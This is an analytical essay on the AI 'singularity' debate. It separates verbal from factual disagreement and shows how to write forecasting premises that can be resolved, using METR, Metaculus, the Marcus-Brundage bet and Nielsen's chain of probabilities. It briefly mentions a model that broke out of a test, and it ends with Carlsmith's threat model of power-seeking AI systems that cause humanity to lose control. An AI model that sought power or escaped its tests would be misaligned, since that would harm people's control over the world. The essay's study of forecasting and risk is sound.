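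Some people may also have said things they did not believe. Marcus wrote that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, and Crowcroft thought the aim was to keep the hype going. Cohnitz, following the philosopher Carrie Jenkins, counts a dispute as merely verbal only if both sides are sincere. If Altman was just advertising, he and his critics were not having a verbal dispute in this sense. Barring the word would still be useful, because it replaces a slogan with statements others can check.

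### The part about words: does training a successor count?

A second phrase from Riemer and Peter needs the same analysis. They wrote that today's AI cannot make itself smarter, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke out of its test had the same weights afterwards as before. To get a better model, engineers have to train again, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

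The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts nearly all of this but describes it differently. In remarks quoted by The Week, he said that AI is showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, although it can't yet learn continually. He compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI has started to improve itself, but both accept that a finished model learns nothing lasting from its work.

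The subscript gambit separates the two meanings. Improvement-1 is a running model changing its own weights, and improvement-2 is a model doing work that makes the next model better. Riemer and Peter deny the first and accept a limited form of the second, since they mention models that generate training data and write code for the software around them. Improvement-2 is mostly what matters for whether AI progress will speed itself up, because a loop in which each model helps build its successor could in principle accelerate even if no model ever changed itself.

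The fixed weights may still matter. Perhaps a model that forgets what it learned each day can't do long research projects well, so the loop will stay slow until somebody solves continual learning. That is a factual claim about causes, and people who agree on how to use "itself" can still disagree about it.

The word "exceed" in their definition causes more difficulty. Riemer and Peter say that current systems do not exceed human intelligence, but also that machines and people cannot be ranked on a single scale, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". If they are right, no machine could ever meet their definition of a singularity. Marcus reaches the same verdict and also thinks intelligence has many dimensions, but he expects that machines may well surpass people some day. His agreement with Riemer and Peter is therefore partly verbal. If all three also stopped using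 the word "intelligence" and listed tasks instead, they could check whether they differ.

### The part about facts

Once the parties have settled what these words mean, at least two questions about the present remain: how much AI research AI systems now do, and whether AI progress is speeding up.

Crowcroft's "slowly arriving" is one answer to the first question. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI, which rose steeply between March and August. Crowcroft may have meant the industry as a whole, or may not have known the figures. He is also unimpressed by the principle, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. More evidence about the share might therefore change his view of the facts but not of the word.

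AI's share of the research matters to Riemer and Peter only at the extreme. Suppose they and Altman agreed that AI did a quarter of the research at every leading company. Altman would presumably still say that the singularity had begun, and they would still say that it hadn't, because people would still start each round of training. By Chalmers's test, their dispute is therefore not about whether AI does a quarter of the research. If AI systems also decided when to train a successor and trained it without human help, Riemer and Peter would lose one of their two reasons for saying no.

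The evidence on speed is weaker. Clark reported that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did during the company's first four years. But a company can write ten times as much code without its models improving ten times as fast, especially if experiments or computing power limit progress. Seth also warned against treating how steep an exponential curve looks as evidence of a critical point.

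People also disagree about whether we can still stop or steer the process. Bostrom, like Altman in 2025, compared it to falling into a black hole, where someone passes the event horizon without noticing. If AI had such a threshold, we could agree about everything visible today and still disagree about whether we had crossed it. Marcus answers that we could switch the systems off and that greed is why we don't. Agreeing on a definition would not settle this dispute, because it is about what would happen if people tried.

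Later statements by the same people have made some of the factual disagreement easier to see. On 31 August Musk predicted, without using the disputed word, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His date implies that AI can't do all of this yet. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, seriously doubts the prediction. He notes that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and says that Musk ignored his offers to bet a million dollars on each forecast. In December Marcus told a conference in Dubai that nobody would reach artificial general intelligence in 2027, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026). Musk and Marcus clearly expect different things, although "superhuman" would need a more precise definition before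 anyone could settle a bet on it.

*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman said "we are on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast episode released on 6 December. This is strange, because in July he had said that we were in it. He had not become less impressed with AI in between, since he also said that current models were obviously capable of new discoveries and that the next ones would invent things that had been impossible before. Most likely, he was using the word for something bigger in December, though he may have been speaking loosely both times.

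Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, but several of Altman's other statements in that interview are informative without one. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He thought gross domestic product might fall while people's lives became much better, because AI would make things so cheap. An economy like that might never meet Nordhaus's threshold.

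At least one dispute that summer was about facts. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on the test for a singularity but disagreed on whether AI had passed it, so defining the word more carefully would not resolve their disagreement.

### Measuring how much of a gap is verbal

Chalmers's method identifies the verbal part of a dispute but does not measure it. When forecasters give probabilities, simple arithmetic can do so. Ask each of them for a probability under both definitions. Suppose Ana and Ben answer as follows for 2035:

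| | Singularity-1 | Singularity-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ana uses the word for singularity-1, so her probability is 0.8. Ben uses it for singularity-2, so his is 0.1. If Ana switched to Ben's definition and kept her beliefs, her figure would fall to 0.2, so 0.6 of the 0.7 gap comes from the difference in definitions. The remaining 0.1 comes from their disagreement about how likely singularity-2 is.

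We could also have started with the beliefs. Under Ana's definition, the two forecasters' probabilities differ by 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Switching Ben from her definition to his own then lowers his probability from 0.7 to 0.1, a change of 0.6. Both orders give the same split because the change of definition lowers both forecasters' probabilities by the same amount.

The numbers are often less convenient. Let Ana now give 0.7 to singularity-2, and leave everything else as it was:

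| | Singularity-1 | Singularity-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The headline figures are still 0.8 and 0.1. If we change the definition first, Ana's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.7, so the definition accounts for 0.1 of the gap and the difference in belief accounts for 0.6. If we compare beliefs first, Ana and Ben differ by 0.1 on singularity-1, and Ben's change of definition accounts for the other 0.6. The dispute can therefore look mostly factual or mostly verbal, depending on the order of calculation.

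In symbols, write a₁ and a₂ for Ana's two probabilities and b₁ and b₂ for Ben's. The headline gap, a₁ − b₂, can be split in two ways:

- definition first: (a₁ − a₂) + (a₂ − b₂)
- belief first: (a₁ − b₁) + (b₁ − b₂)

The definition's share is a₁ − a₂ in the first line and b₁ − b₂ in the second. These are equal only if switching definitions changes both people's probabilities by the same amount.

When the two orders give different splits, it is better to report all four numbers than to choose one split or average the two. Averaging would give 0.35 for each part here, but it would hide that Ana and Ben nearly agree that AI will do much of the work of improving AI and disagree about whether it will then design its successors without help. Singularity-2 implies singularity-1 here, because machines that design their successors without help are doing the work of making better AI. We can therefore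 divide the probability of the second by that of the first to get the conditional probability, which is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88%, for Ana and 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%, for Ben. That is a large factual disagreement, and they should discuss it next.

The same table can show when two forecasters agree only in words. Suppose Ana and Ben both announce 50%. Ana gives 0.5 to singularity-1 and 0.1 to singularity-2, while Ben gives 0.9 and 0.5. Their announcements match only because Ana is reporting her probability for singularity-1 and Ben is reporting his for singularity-2. Under either definition, their probabilities differ by 0.4.

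The test assumes that both people understand the two definitions the same way. If Ana counts 20% of research work as "substantial" and Ben requires 60%, part of the difference in belief recorded in the table is still a difference over words.

### When the word itself matters

Setting the word aside makes sense for people who only want to know what will happen, but not everyone can do it. Chalmers mentions law and contracts, where someone has to decide whether a word covers a case before anyone knows what they owe. The ticket that pays Ana a dollar "if the singularity comes by 2035" is such a contract. She and Ben could agree on every event up to 2035 and still disagree about whether she is owed the dollar.

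The US order of September 2026 that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents raises the same problem. If a federal rule applies to "Super Intelligence", an official may have to decide whether it covers a program that sorts applications. The answer depends on the legal definition, not on the fact that the program is much less clever than a person. Words also have associations that a definition can't remove. Chalmers's examples are "torture" and "terrorism", which change how people judge the acts they are applied to. A citizen who reads that an agency uses "Super Intelligence" may well imagine something far more capable than a sorting program.

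People can also disagree about what a word *ought* to mean. Chalmers interprets the argument about Pluto as one in which astronomers knew what Pluto was like and were deciding which use of "planet" would serve science and the public best. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call such exchanges metalinguistic negotiations. They hold that two speakers can genuinely disagree about how to use a word even when they mean different things by it.

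Some of the 2026 dispute fits this description. Clark wanted economists, bankers and officials to expect rapid change and prepare for it, and "the singularity is here" is a forceful way to tell them. Riemer and Peter worried that dramatic language about AI makes a security failure look like a machine waking up, and so excuses the company responsible. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". Each choice of words might lead people to act more or less wisely. We could study those effects, but which of them matters most depends partly on values, and Ana and Ben's table covers neither the effects nor the values.

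The method can also leave people without words for their disagreement. Two people may agree about a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it is conscious. If we bar "conscious", they will talk about whether the mouse has experiences, and if we bar that too, they will soon have no other way to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks that a few concepts, which he calls bedrock concepts, are so basic that nobody can explain a dispute about them in simpler terms. His candidates include consciousness, existence and the moral "ought", so he does not conclude that the dispute about the mouse is verbal.

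"Singularity" is not a bedrock concept. If people agreed about every machine, experiment and growth figure but still argued over whether to call the result a singularity, they would be arguing about a word. Some definitions do include a bedrock concept, though. If a forecaster requires the machines to be conscious, or counts uploading human minds only if the copies have experiences, the question may remain open however much data we have about what the machines can do. Once people agree about the singularity's effects, any remaining dispute over Altman's claim that it will be good for the world also involves a bedrock concept, "ought".

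Cohnitz thinks Chalmers's test can make a verbal dispute look substantive. He uses an example from Chalmers's other work, in which people and Martians look at two apples on a table. The people count two objects, but the Martians count three because for them the two apples together make up another object. Both could agree that there are two human-objects and three Martian-objects. But suppose each species has its own basic concept of existence and can't acquire the other's. The people will insist that the third object doesn't exist, the Martians will insist that it does, and no change of vocabulary will help. The dispute then looks substantive by Chalmers's test, but Cohnitz argues that the two species are still talking past each other.

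He therefore distinguishes two kinds of conceptual disagreement. Fully rational people would resolve a shallow one by separating the meanings involved, all of which they can understand. A deep one also comes from a difference in meaning, but separating the meanings doesn't end it. So when two people can no longer restate their dispute in other words, they may have reached a real question or only a difference between their concepts, and Cohnitz concedes that they need other evidence to tell which.

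The disagreement over "intelligence" looks shallow in Cohnitz's sense, even though that word is perhaps the most likely in the singularity dispute to cause a deep one. Riemer and Peter hold that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs, while Good's definition mentions only what a machine can do. Yet both sides can discuss whether a program drafts a better contract than a lawyer, and each can understand what the other means by "intelligence". Distinguishing the two meanings should therefore be enough to end the disagreement.

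## Writing a premise that can be given a probability

Even after the method of elimination has removed the word "singularity", the remaining sentences about AI may be too vague to be given a probability. Ana and Ben could both give 70% to "AI will do a substantial share of AI research by 2035" and then argue in 2035 about whether it had come true.

Professional forecasters publish vague sentences too. Every autumn the investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions for the next twelve months in his *State of AI Report*, and a year later he grades them. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the last of the nine predictions for 2027 is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Whoever grades it will have to decide what AGI means, and will already know what AI can do by then.

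Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives 90% to a much more careful prediction. By the end of March 2027, AI agents will be able to do software engineering tasks that take people eight hours or more, at a success rate of at least 50%, according to METR or other public evaluations. (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) This has four of the five parts that a premise needs:

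- a measured quantity, here the length in human working hours of the tasks that AI agents complete half the time
- a threshold of eight hours
- a deadline, the end of March 2027
- a source that settles the matter, METR or another public evaluator

The missing part is a rule for borderline cases. If METR's figure were seven hours and another evaluator's were nine, both sides could say they had won. Khoja includes one in a different question, about an AI system that enforces the touch-move rule in chess, which requires players to move a piece they have touched. When people would find a case ambiguous, the system has to give a reasonable justification for its ruling more than 90% of the time.

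These five parts make up a premise's resolution criteria.

### The clairvoyant test

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, devised a test of whether a sentence is precise enough to be given a probability. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future, including the reading on any instrument, but who uses no judgement and won't guess what we meant. A sentence passes if she can call it true or false without asking us anything. She could say whether the rain gauge at Heathrow will collect more than 10 millimetres next Tuesday, but before she could say whether Tuesday will be wet, she would have to ask how much rain counts, and where.

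The clairvoyant test checks only whether a premise has a clear meaning. Ana and Ben have no clairvoyant, so they also need a source they can look up. The clairvoyant would know whether a company's secret model passed a particular test last week, but Ana and Ben could never settle a bet on it.

Some premises are easy to understand but can't be checked. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses "parity" to mean the point when the leading AI company would be hurt less by losing all its technical staff than by losing its AI agents. That is close to what many people want to know, but no company will try both, and we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

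### Five drafts of one premise

Suppose Ana starts with "AI will rapidly improve itself". The clairvoyant would have to ask which AI systems she means, whether training a successor counts as improving "itself", how fast "rapidly" is, and by what date the improvement must happen.

Ana's second draft is "By the end of 2028, AI systems will do nearly all AI research, and AI will progress much faster than it does now." It has a deadline and counts work on a successor, but it doesn't define "nearly all" or "much faster" or specify how to measure either.

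For her third draft she borrows numbers from a survey. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to consider the argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave an "even chance" (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct. The argument is imprecise despite its numbers, because technological progress has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether it has become ten times faster. "Could" is also a problem, because the claim can be true even if the loop never has that effect. A respondent who expects progress to become five times faster might or might not call the argument "broadly correct".

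The fourth draft uses a measured quantity: "The length of software task that the best AI system completes with 50% success, as METR measures it, will double at least twice as many times in 2028 as in 2025." The number of doublings between two lengths is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so a rise from one hour to eight is three doublings. The clairvoyant can almost answer now, but she still has to ask whether unreleased systems count and which figure to use if METR later revises its estimates.

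Ana also needs a rule for what happens if METR's tests become too easy. Suppose there were three doublings in 2025. Her premise then requires six in 2028, a 64-fold rise. If systems started the year able to do tasks that take a person a month, they would have to end it able to do tasks that take more than five years, and METR may well have none that long. Ana and Ben could agree to cancel the bet in that case, but they would mostly be cancelling it in the futures where AI improved fastest. Or they could use the highest figure METR considers reliable, but then the premise might be judged false even if AI had sped up that much. Ana chooses the second rule because it always settles the bet, and accepts that it will make her probability somewhat low.

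Her fifth draft keeps the threshold and adds the rules. It counts only publicly released systems and uses the figures on METR's website on 31 March 2029. If METR can give only a lower limit for a system, that limit is the figure. If METR has stopped publishing, the premise counts as false. The clairvoyant can now answer by reading a web page and doing a little arithmetic.

But the fifth draft no longer mentions who does the research, and more computing power or more human researchers could produce the same doublings. Ana therefore writes a second premise, that Anthropic will report that in December 2028 AI completed at least 90% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision. (The figure for August 2026 was 26%.) If Anthropic publishes no figure, this premise counts as false too. Ben may reasonably object to relying on a company with an interest in the answer.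 Both premises could also be true without AI's research having caused the doublings, so Ana would still have to argue for that link.

### Measuring a takeoff by the economy

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used world output, which official statistics already measure, to define a slow "takeoff", meaning a slow transition to a world that AI has transformed. Takeoff is slow by his definition if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), close to Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, while doubling in one year takes growth of 100%.

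The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, nearly every fast takeoff would count as slow, because output that barely grows for three years and then doubles in the fourth has also doubled over the four years.

Christiano's probabilities still caused a misunderstanding. In an online discussion in 2022, he guessed about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and 40% by 2040. This surprised a reader, because Christiano had also written that transformative AI was more likely to be a matter of years than decades, and perhaps only months. The reader took the 40% to mean that transformative AI was probably decades away, but wondered whether it was wrong to equate transformative AI with a singularity.

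Christiano explained that his "years" ran from when AI has a large impact, such as raising economic output by 10% or automating a significant fraction of knowledge work, to when it has a transformative one, such as a singularity or an economy that doubles every year or two. He thought AI's impact at the time was very small by that standard. His two statements were consistent because one period started on the day he wrote and the other started with an event that had not happened yet. A premise that contains a length of time has to include the starting point.

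### Two questions about general AI

Members of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when an event will happen, and the site combines their answers. Its question on general AI requires a single unified software system that meets several criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, describes the first criterion as reliably passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with the system as they try to tell it from a person. The system must also answer exam questions in many fields, write working programs, and use a robot to assemble a model car.

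Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open on 6 December 2026, and the combined estimate of about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030. At the end of October 2025, the estimate was June 2033.

The estimate for an easier question moved the other way. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a system that could pass a simpler Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than a hundred hours of play. Around January 2025, the estimate on Metaculus was December 2026. By the end of October 2025, it was October 2027, although AI systems had improved a great deal in the meantime.

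The Atari game may explain the delay, since companies have little commercial reason to make a general-purpose model learn a game from 1984. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met the other three criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the successes to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the question requires one system to meet all four criteria. Someone who ticks off each criterion when any model meets it is therefore answering an easier question.

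The source needed to resolve a question can also disappear. The simpler Turing test is the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. A separate question about the medal itself, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous", presumably because nobody was running the contest any more. The weakly general AI question can still be resolved, since it requires only a test of that type.

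### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do four of them: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing anything, and learning a new video game within hours. Two require an expert: writing sound legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of what the best people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

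Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If p is Brundage's probability of winning, the bet is fair to him when 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. The bet favors Marcus at any probability below that, so we can infer very little about his beliefs from his accepting it. He and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

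"Pulitzer-calibre" fails the clairvoyant test, so Marcus and Brundage leave the verdict to a panel of judges they both accept, with broad discretion. The clairvoyant can say what the judges will decide, but a forecaster then has to predict the judges' decision as well as the technology. Marcus and Brundage have also had to clarify the tasks. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last one, they proposed testing AI on 20 papers that rely only on mathematics already in formal libraries, and requiring success on all 20.

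The bet is still open. In the summer of 2026 Marcus counted at most two tasks as done, but he is a party to the bet, the judges have not ruled, and AI has improved since then.

### How far wording moves the answers

The gap of decades that Grace and colleagues found in 2023 between machines doing every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and machines doing every occupation ("full automation of labor") had also appeared in their two earlier surveys. Each time they put the two questions to separate, randomly chosen groups of AI researchers, and both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

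| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The order is odd, and so is the size of the gap. If an occupation is seen as one complicated task, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. "Every task" is then the stronger claim and can't come true first.

*High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* considers possible explanations and finds none completely satisfactory. One is that only the first group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that some respondents may have thought of tasks as purely mental and occupations as including physical work. The explanation it tentatively favors is that people had different ideas of what a "task" is. Just before answering, many respondents in the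 first group had considered small tasks such as folding laundry, while those in the second had considered surgeons, AI researchers and an occupation they expected machines to take over last. These examples may have changed what "all" brought to mind.

Even the form of the answer can change the forecast when the event and its definition stay the same. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which was 17 years away on average. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

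The survey's 2024 round seems to be unpublished. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed its results as "coming soon", but none had appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still relied on the 2023 figures and warned that different framings produced substantially different results. Depending on the framing, Ana could truthfully report that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2047, while Ben could report 2116.

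### When a share of votes becomes a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported some of the first results. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days, and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

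But the 23% was a forecast of a share of votes. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out, the experts were asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the state of AI.

Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be a little better than the moderate scenario, and that 23% of the panel will therefore choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible, while the second gives it a 23% chance. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability of a majority from 0 to almost 46%, because a 46% chance that half the panel chooses "rapid" is already enough to produce an expected share of 23%.

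"Best matching" causes a second problem, because a scenario can be the closest of three even if most of it doesn't come true. The critic also considered the slow scenario very ambitious. Anyone who expected less progress than it describes still had to choose "slow", so a vote for "slow" doesn't show that the voter expected that scenario to come true.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism about wording and changed its report. A comment under its *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say that AI "most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but harder to use, since most readers want to know how likely rapid progress is. The institute's later question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that *most* of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

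### What precision costs

A premise's precise criteria can be met without the event people cared about happening. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles to test whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules. Metaculus' question about these puzzles, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), resolved on 20 December 2024, about a year and a half before its four forecasters expected. Few people would say that general AI arrived that day. On the version in use in July 2026, the best system scored 30.2%, Live Science reports, while people generally score close to 100%.

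On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put a 76% chance on a system meeting the general AI question's criteria even though the market's creator wouldn't call it AGI. Seven people are too few for the number to mean much, but this possibility is the right thing to check.

The opposite error occurs when a claim is true but its criteria are not met, or nobody checks. In August 2026 Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January. One was that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake. She marked it unclear because every component seemed to exist, but she had not seen anyone put them together, and the two AI models that helped her with the scoring gave different answers about whether it had happened. For most purposes, AI's ability to plan a party matters more than a documented example.

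Another of her predictions was about AI writing, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. Several people told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper. She called the prediction ambiguous as worded but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. Litt had made a similar bet in 2025, against AI producing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported that same August that he had conceded.

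There is a trade-off between criteria that anyone can check and criteria that capture what people meant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that people who rely on prediction markets and Metaculus keep running into resolution criteria that somebody has gamed. Judges with discretion, like those in the Marcus and Brundage bet, make gaming harder, but they also make it less certain in advance how a given outcome will be judged.

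### Several indicators for one claim

Forecasters can also use several imperfect indicators, so that no single one decides the matter. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) define "crash" using the revenues of three prominent AI-related companies. Two of three criteria must be met, one of which is that Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. If they had used only one company, a fraud or a boardroom quarrel there could have decided the bet while the rest of the market did well.

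Suppose each of three indicators gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more of them are wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so requiring two out of three roughly halves the error. If all three go wrong for the same reason, the error stays at 20%.

Shared causes are a concern for claims about AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers indirect signs that AI is taking over research work, including AI companies' value per employee and the share of entry-level workers among new hires. The median expert expected value per employee at top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million in 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030. But a stock market boom could raise that figure without any change in who does the research, and the economy also affects entry-level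 hiring. Ana would do better to combine METR's task lengths with Anthropic's research share and one financial measure, because these are less likely to all be wrong at once.

People can accept the same indicators and still disagree about how many are enough. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, whose argument Johnson summarises for the university, use three tiers of evidence for general intelligence, which are ordinary conversation and literacy, expert work such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that AGI is already here, because current models meet the first two tiers and few people meet the third. Marcus and Brundage require more. AI must do at least eight of their ten tasks, including at least two of the four that are at the limit of human ability. The two groups differ about what the word AGI should require, so it is better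 to give a probability for each indicator as well as for the combination.

Whatever indicators Ana uses, she can put a number on the remaining gap between them and her claim. Let I be the statement that at least two of her three indicators come out true, and C the claim she cares about, that AI is rapidly improving AI. Then

P(C) = P(I) × P(C|I) + P(not I) × P(C|not I)

Say she gives I a probability of 0.4. She thinks C would be true in 75% of the cases where I is true, and in 10% of the cases where I is false, because the indicators can miss it. Her probability for C is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Ana and Ben can find out whether I is true by looking it up in 2029. The 75% and 10% depend on what she means by C, and Ben can challenge them now.

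## Combining premises into one forecast

A forecaster can combine the probabilities of the premises using the chain rule. The result is right if every factor is right, but an error in any factor carries over to the product, and forecasters often err in the same direction on every factor.

### A range for a reasonable person

Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could assign to human-level AI within a hundred years (A), to rapid self-improvement if A happens (B), and to a transformed world if B happens (C). He did not argue for a single probability of a singularity.

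For A he allowed 0.1 to 0.9. He thought going below 0.1 would take a deep insight into how human thought works, which nobody had. Going above 0.9 would ignore obstacles nobody had found yet and the chance, at least a few per cent, that civilisation suffers a major setback within the century. He gave B the same range for similar reasons, and C a range of 0.2 to 0.9. He distrusted extreme numbers because people are usually overconfident. In an experiment from 1960, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

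Nielsen also gave a narrower set of ranges for people with moderate views. Multiplying the ends of each set gives these results:

| | A | B given A | C given B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reasonable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Lowest moderate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Highest moderate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Highest reasonable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Nielsen was most struck by the 0.2%. Someone who calls the singularity nonsense presumably gives it a much lower probability than that, and Nielsen thought such a person should have to argue for it. He wrote around 2010, and the lower end of his range for A looks much harder to defend now. A reader who puts A between 0.9 and 0.99 today, and keeps his other two ranges, gets a forecast of 1.8% to 80%.

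An anonymous reader objected that the answer depends on how many steps Nielsen chose. Suppose we add a step D between B and C: the machines take an interest in the physical world, instead of going off into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing. If C needs D, and D needs B, then

P(C|B) = P(D|B) × P(C|D)

whatever the numbers are. The reader accepted the equation but pointed to the ranges. If both new factors get a cautious 0.2 to 0.9, C given B runs from 0.04 to 0.81, when it used to run from 0.2 to 0.9. The bottom of the final range falls from 0.2% to 0.04% and the top from 73% to 66%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. To keep the old range, the two new factors would have to run from about 0.45 to 0.95 each. With eight steps, and bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 on every one, the range would stretch from one in a hundred million to 43%.

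The longest chain that the reader proposed included several steps between somebody inventing software for human-level intelligence and somebody running it long enough to reach that level. With low probabilities on each step, the chance that a working design would ever be run for that long was below 1%. Nielsen found this absurd, since hardly any important technology has been withheld for long. His check works for any chain. A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of a few neighbouring steps and consider whether the result would be believable as a single statement.

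I think the natural reading of this exchange is that both were right.

The equation holds for any number of steps, but it does not determine how cautious to be about each one, so the forecast depends partly on how many steps the forecaster chooses.

Another reader doubted that people's estimates obey the equation at all. Someone who is asked for the probability of an event, and later for the probabilities of its parts, will probably give inconsistent answers. Few people can tell one chance in ten thousand from one in ten million. This reader thought that asking directly for the probability of the event would give a better estimate than combining the probabilities of its parts.

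Nielsen was less troubled by the objection that software minds could transform the world without B. He agreed that such a world would be remarkable, but explained that by C he meant humans losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth, which software that only matches people would not cause.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-documented use of the method is a forecast by Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he estimated the probability that people will lose control of the world to AI systems by 2070. His forecast concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would let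 them do.

Each probability in the table supposes that all the lines above it are true:

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
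| Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith left a 20% chance that incentives would be weak because collections of specialised programs might do most jobs without planning or strategic awareness. He gave only 40% to the fifth line because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control, and people who had seen damage on that scale might well act in time.

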